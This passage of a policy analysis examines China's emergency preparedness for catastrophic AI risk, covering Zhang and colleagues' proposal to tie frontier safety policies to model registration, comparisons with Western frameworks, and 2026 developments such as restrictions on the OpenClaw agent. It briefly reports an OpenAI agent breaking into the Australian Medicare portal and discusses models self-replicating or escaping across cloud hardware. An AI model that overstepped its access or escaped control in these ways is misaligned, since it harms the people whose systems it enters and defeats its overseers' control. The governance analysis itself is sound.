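A grading system based on losses and harm also handles near misses badly. If a test shows that an unreleased model can design a pathogen, nobody has lost money or fallen ill, so the company might give the discovery the lowest grade or not count it as an incident. Ortega's proposed American regime would cover near misses, but not those involving unreleased models.

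TC260 updated a separate document, the AI Safety Governance Framework, in the same month. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found growing concern in it about loss of control and the misuse of open-source models, alongside its older focus on information content. The framework is not binding, and TC260 has not yet turned its concerns about catastrophe into emergency procedures.

### Adding catastrophic risk to the registration system

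Zhang and colleagues propose a way to do this in a paper that first appeared in November 2025 as *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk*. They presented the current version in June 2026 at FAccT, an academic conference on computing and society. They count an AI event as a catastrophe if it could be expected to cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage.

They found that Chinese regulators already require checks before release and incident reports, but aim them mainly at content and ordinary security problems. Much less exists to reduce the risk of a catastrophe while a company is still developing a model. For example, a technical standard from April 2025 lists 31 risks to test for, in areas such as content, discrimination and reliability. In a draft from February 2024, officials had also told developers to pay attention to AI that copies itself, writes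 malware or helps to make biological or chemical weapons, but they don't seem to have made these dangers part of the required tests.

Zhang and colleagues want every frontier developer in China to have a *frontier safety policy*, a type of document that Anthropic introduced in 2023. In it, a company commits in advance to specific safeguards if its model reaches certain levels of ability. For instance, if tests show that a model gives novices real help with a biological weapon, the company might have to install stronger filters and better protect the model's weights before releasing it.

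China could add this requirement to its existing registration process for generative AI. Since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI model capable of influencing public opinion has had to register it and pass a security assessment, which includes showing that the model upholds "core socialist values". Under the proposal, regulators would approve a model only if its developer also had a frontier safety policy and the model passed tests for catastrophic risks. The policy would have to include several thresholds above the current model's abilities, so that the developer would have safeguards ready before finishing the next model. Regulators could set the thresholds themselves or let each developer choose.

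To prepare, developers would also warn one another about threats and weaknesses and set up a direct channel to the authorities. They would test their models regularly and watch for suspicious requests. Cloud companies would look for signs that a model was copying itself across their machines.

Once an emergency began, the developer would restrict or suspend both public and staff access to the dangerous model and report to the authorities. It could call in outside experts it had already vetted. Cloud companies could cut off the hardware that an escaped model needed to spread. Afterwards, investigators would look for failures without assigning blame. The companies and agencies would then rehearse the incident regularly so that staff remembered the lessons.

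The registration system would be a poor way to control internal models, because companies register only what they offer to the public. The OpenAI agent that broke into the Australian Medicare portal, for example, would never have needed approval. Regulators could require the safety policy to cover internal use, but they would have to check compliance some other way.

Open models are another difficulty because their developers can't suspend access to them in an emergency. DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese developer, publishes the weights of its models. Compulsory tests before release are therefore more valuable in China than in countries whose developers keep their weights private, but regulators can't recall a model they approved by mistake.

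Zhang and colleagues compare their main interest to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. They acknowledge that safety policies help more with prevention and monitoring than with emergency response, and that the policies may miss dangers nobody thought to test for. The policies also depend on companies keeping their commitments.

### Safety frameworks elsewhere

The European Union's voluntary code of practice asks developers to write a safety framework before they put a model on the market. The framework must include at least one level of risk that no current model has reached, and developers estimate when their models will pass the highest level. California already requires large developers to publish and follow such a framework, and New York will from January 2027. Developers don't need a regulator's approval to release a model in any of these places. A safety policy tied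 to the Chinese registration system could therefore be stricter than any of these rules, though Zhang and colleagues warn that government-led systems can become rigid.

Chinese companies have done less to manage AI risks than their government's statements might suggest. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI promised to publish safety frameworks, but none had done so by December 2025. In total, eight of the 20 signatories, not all of them Chinese, had broken this promise. A Concordia AI survey found that only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results from their risk evaluations. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for hacking and self-replication but has not released the results.

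A Chinese template already exists in the framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risks. A model that crosses a red line may face limits on its release or further development. One red line for biology is lowering the barriers to acquiring and spreading harmful agents.

Voluntary policies can also weaken under competition. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. Zhang and colleagues cite this as a reason for binding rules. Their argument is good, but governments face the same competitive pressure. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) says that the Chinese leadership's immediate priority has been to promote AI for economic growth. The leadership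 might not want to hold back Chinese companies while American ones carried on.

### How independent are the experts?

Yao, Xue and Zhang Hongjiang are hard to describe as civil society if the term means people outside government. Yao and Xue are professors at Tsinghua, a state university. Xue also chairs the national expert committee on AI governance and advises the State Council. Zhang Hongjiang was the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-backed laboratory. Singer and colleagues call experts in this position "policy entrepreneurs" and explain that policy ideas in China often reach the leadership mainly through academics.

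In February 2025 Yao, Xue and the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying helped launch the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes. Singer and colleagues found that its telephone number and address were at Tsinghua. Its leaders credibly claimed government support, but its exact relationship with the state was unclear. It mainly represented China abroad and didn't appear to be set up to test models itself, so it was not yet the kind of national authority the Venice participants had in mind.

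Organisations outside China, such as RAND and CETaS, also have ties to the state. The more important difference may be how openly experts can criticise the government. CLTR told British ministers that they lacked the powers to intervene in a crisis. Zhang and colleagues found a large gap in China's arrangements but wrote that regulators had "laid a strong foundation". They may believe this, and there is some evidence for it, but they may also have chosen the wording to keep officials reading.

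Their paper is only partly a Chinese proposal. Four of its six authors are at Chinese universities, and the other two are at Williams College in the United States and the University of Oxford. Two programmes based in Britain, the ERA Fellowship and the Centre for the Governance of AI, supported the work. Concordia AI is probably the closest Chinese equivalent to the groups behind the British and Australian plans.

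### Did the Venice statement influence the plan?

The statement came early enough to have had some influence on the emergency plan, but official interest in AI safety predated it. In July 2024, two months before the Venice meeting, the Party leadership passed a resolution that linked AI safety with national security. Concordia AI traces the plan's AI entry to that resolution. In late August, Sheehan (2024) reported in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that safety had already moved up Beijing's list of priorities.

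The contents don't match closely either. The Venice participants wanted tripwires, contingency plans and agreements between states, while the national plan has only a single entry in a monitoring list. The TC260 guide is closer to what they wanted because it includes incident reports and drills, but China had begun registering models a year before the Venice meeting.

Some Chinese institutions did pay attention. Tsinghua University's *Western and Chinese scientists* (2024) publicised the statement ten days after the meeting. Experts at Zhongguancun Laboratory, a national laboratory, quoted the Venice meeting when they wrote about TC260's governance framework. Ya-Qin Zhang, who had helped to convene the meeting, said in September 2024 that many governments, "including China", had used results from the dialogues in making policy. He cannot have been referring to a plan issued the following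 February.

There is better evidence that the experts had a slower, more general influence. Xue has long promoted "agile governance", in which regulators match their tools to the type of risk and adjust quickly. In a May 2025 paper on national security, the State Council promised "agile governance, tiered management, and rapid, effective response" for technologies such as AI. Singer and colleagues also saw possible signs of the experts' influence in a speech by President Xi Jinping. These experts probably helped to make catastrophic AI risk a respectable subject in Beijing, but only the people who drafted the emergency plan could say whether the experts got AI included in it.

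### What happened in 2026

Chinese regulators faced a small test early in 2026, when technology companies and local governments rapidly adopted an open-source AI agent called OpenClaw. Zhang and colleagues describe the response. Central regulators restricted the agent at state-owned companies and government agencies because of data security concerns. The national cyber emergency team warned that the agent could misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or essential production data. An industry alliance told organisations to monitor it in real time and eliminate any risks they found.

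The regulators acted quickly, before any known disaster. But they relied partly on the state's control over its own agencies and companies, which would help less against an agent running on thousands of private computers. They responded with warnings and restrictions, apparently without using the national emergency plan.

Most of the other evidence from 2026 concerns intentions. In January the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-affiliated institute, published *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance. It described defences against AI risks as still exploratory and traditional management methods as hard to adapt. In March, The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026) reported that the draft national plan called for better AI rules without giving details. The draft also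 promised better early warning and "immediate response", but in a passage about using AI for public security.

Later in the year Xi told an international AI conference in China that "we must [...] constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He also called for early warning and emergency response systems, according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from MIRI, an American institute that studies the dangers of superintelligence. In April 2025 he had asked the Politburo, the Party's top 24 officials, for much the same systems. The repetition suggests that he still cares about the subject and that the work is unfinished.

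China is also promoting its approach abroad. In August its industry ministry and other Chinese bodies submitted a revised draft on managing security incidents in generative AI to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. The draft is titled *2nd Revised baseline text for X.sim-genAI Guidelines for security incident management* (2026). An international standard could give companies in different countries common terms for describing an incident, which would be useful even if governments never agreed on tripwires.

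Outsiders cannot easily tell how much Chinese companies have changed. In December 2025, *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reported that the standards body had become less transparent. CSET also thought it unclear how far companies would follow the guidelines while rushing to build new models. Little is public about the drills companies have held or the incidents they have reported. The government may have a confidential plan for AI emergencies and rehearse it often, or the entry in the monitoring list may have changed very little. A published plan that named the agency in charge of an AI emergency would be much stronger evidence of preparedness than another speech.
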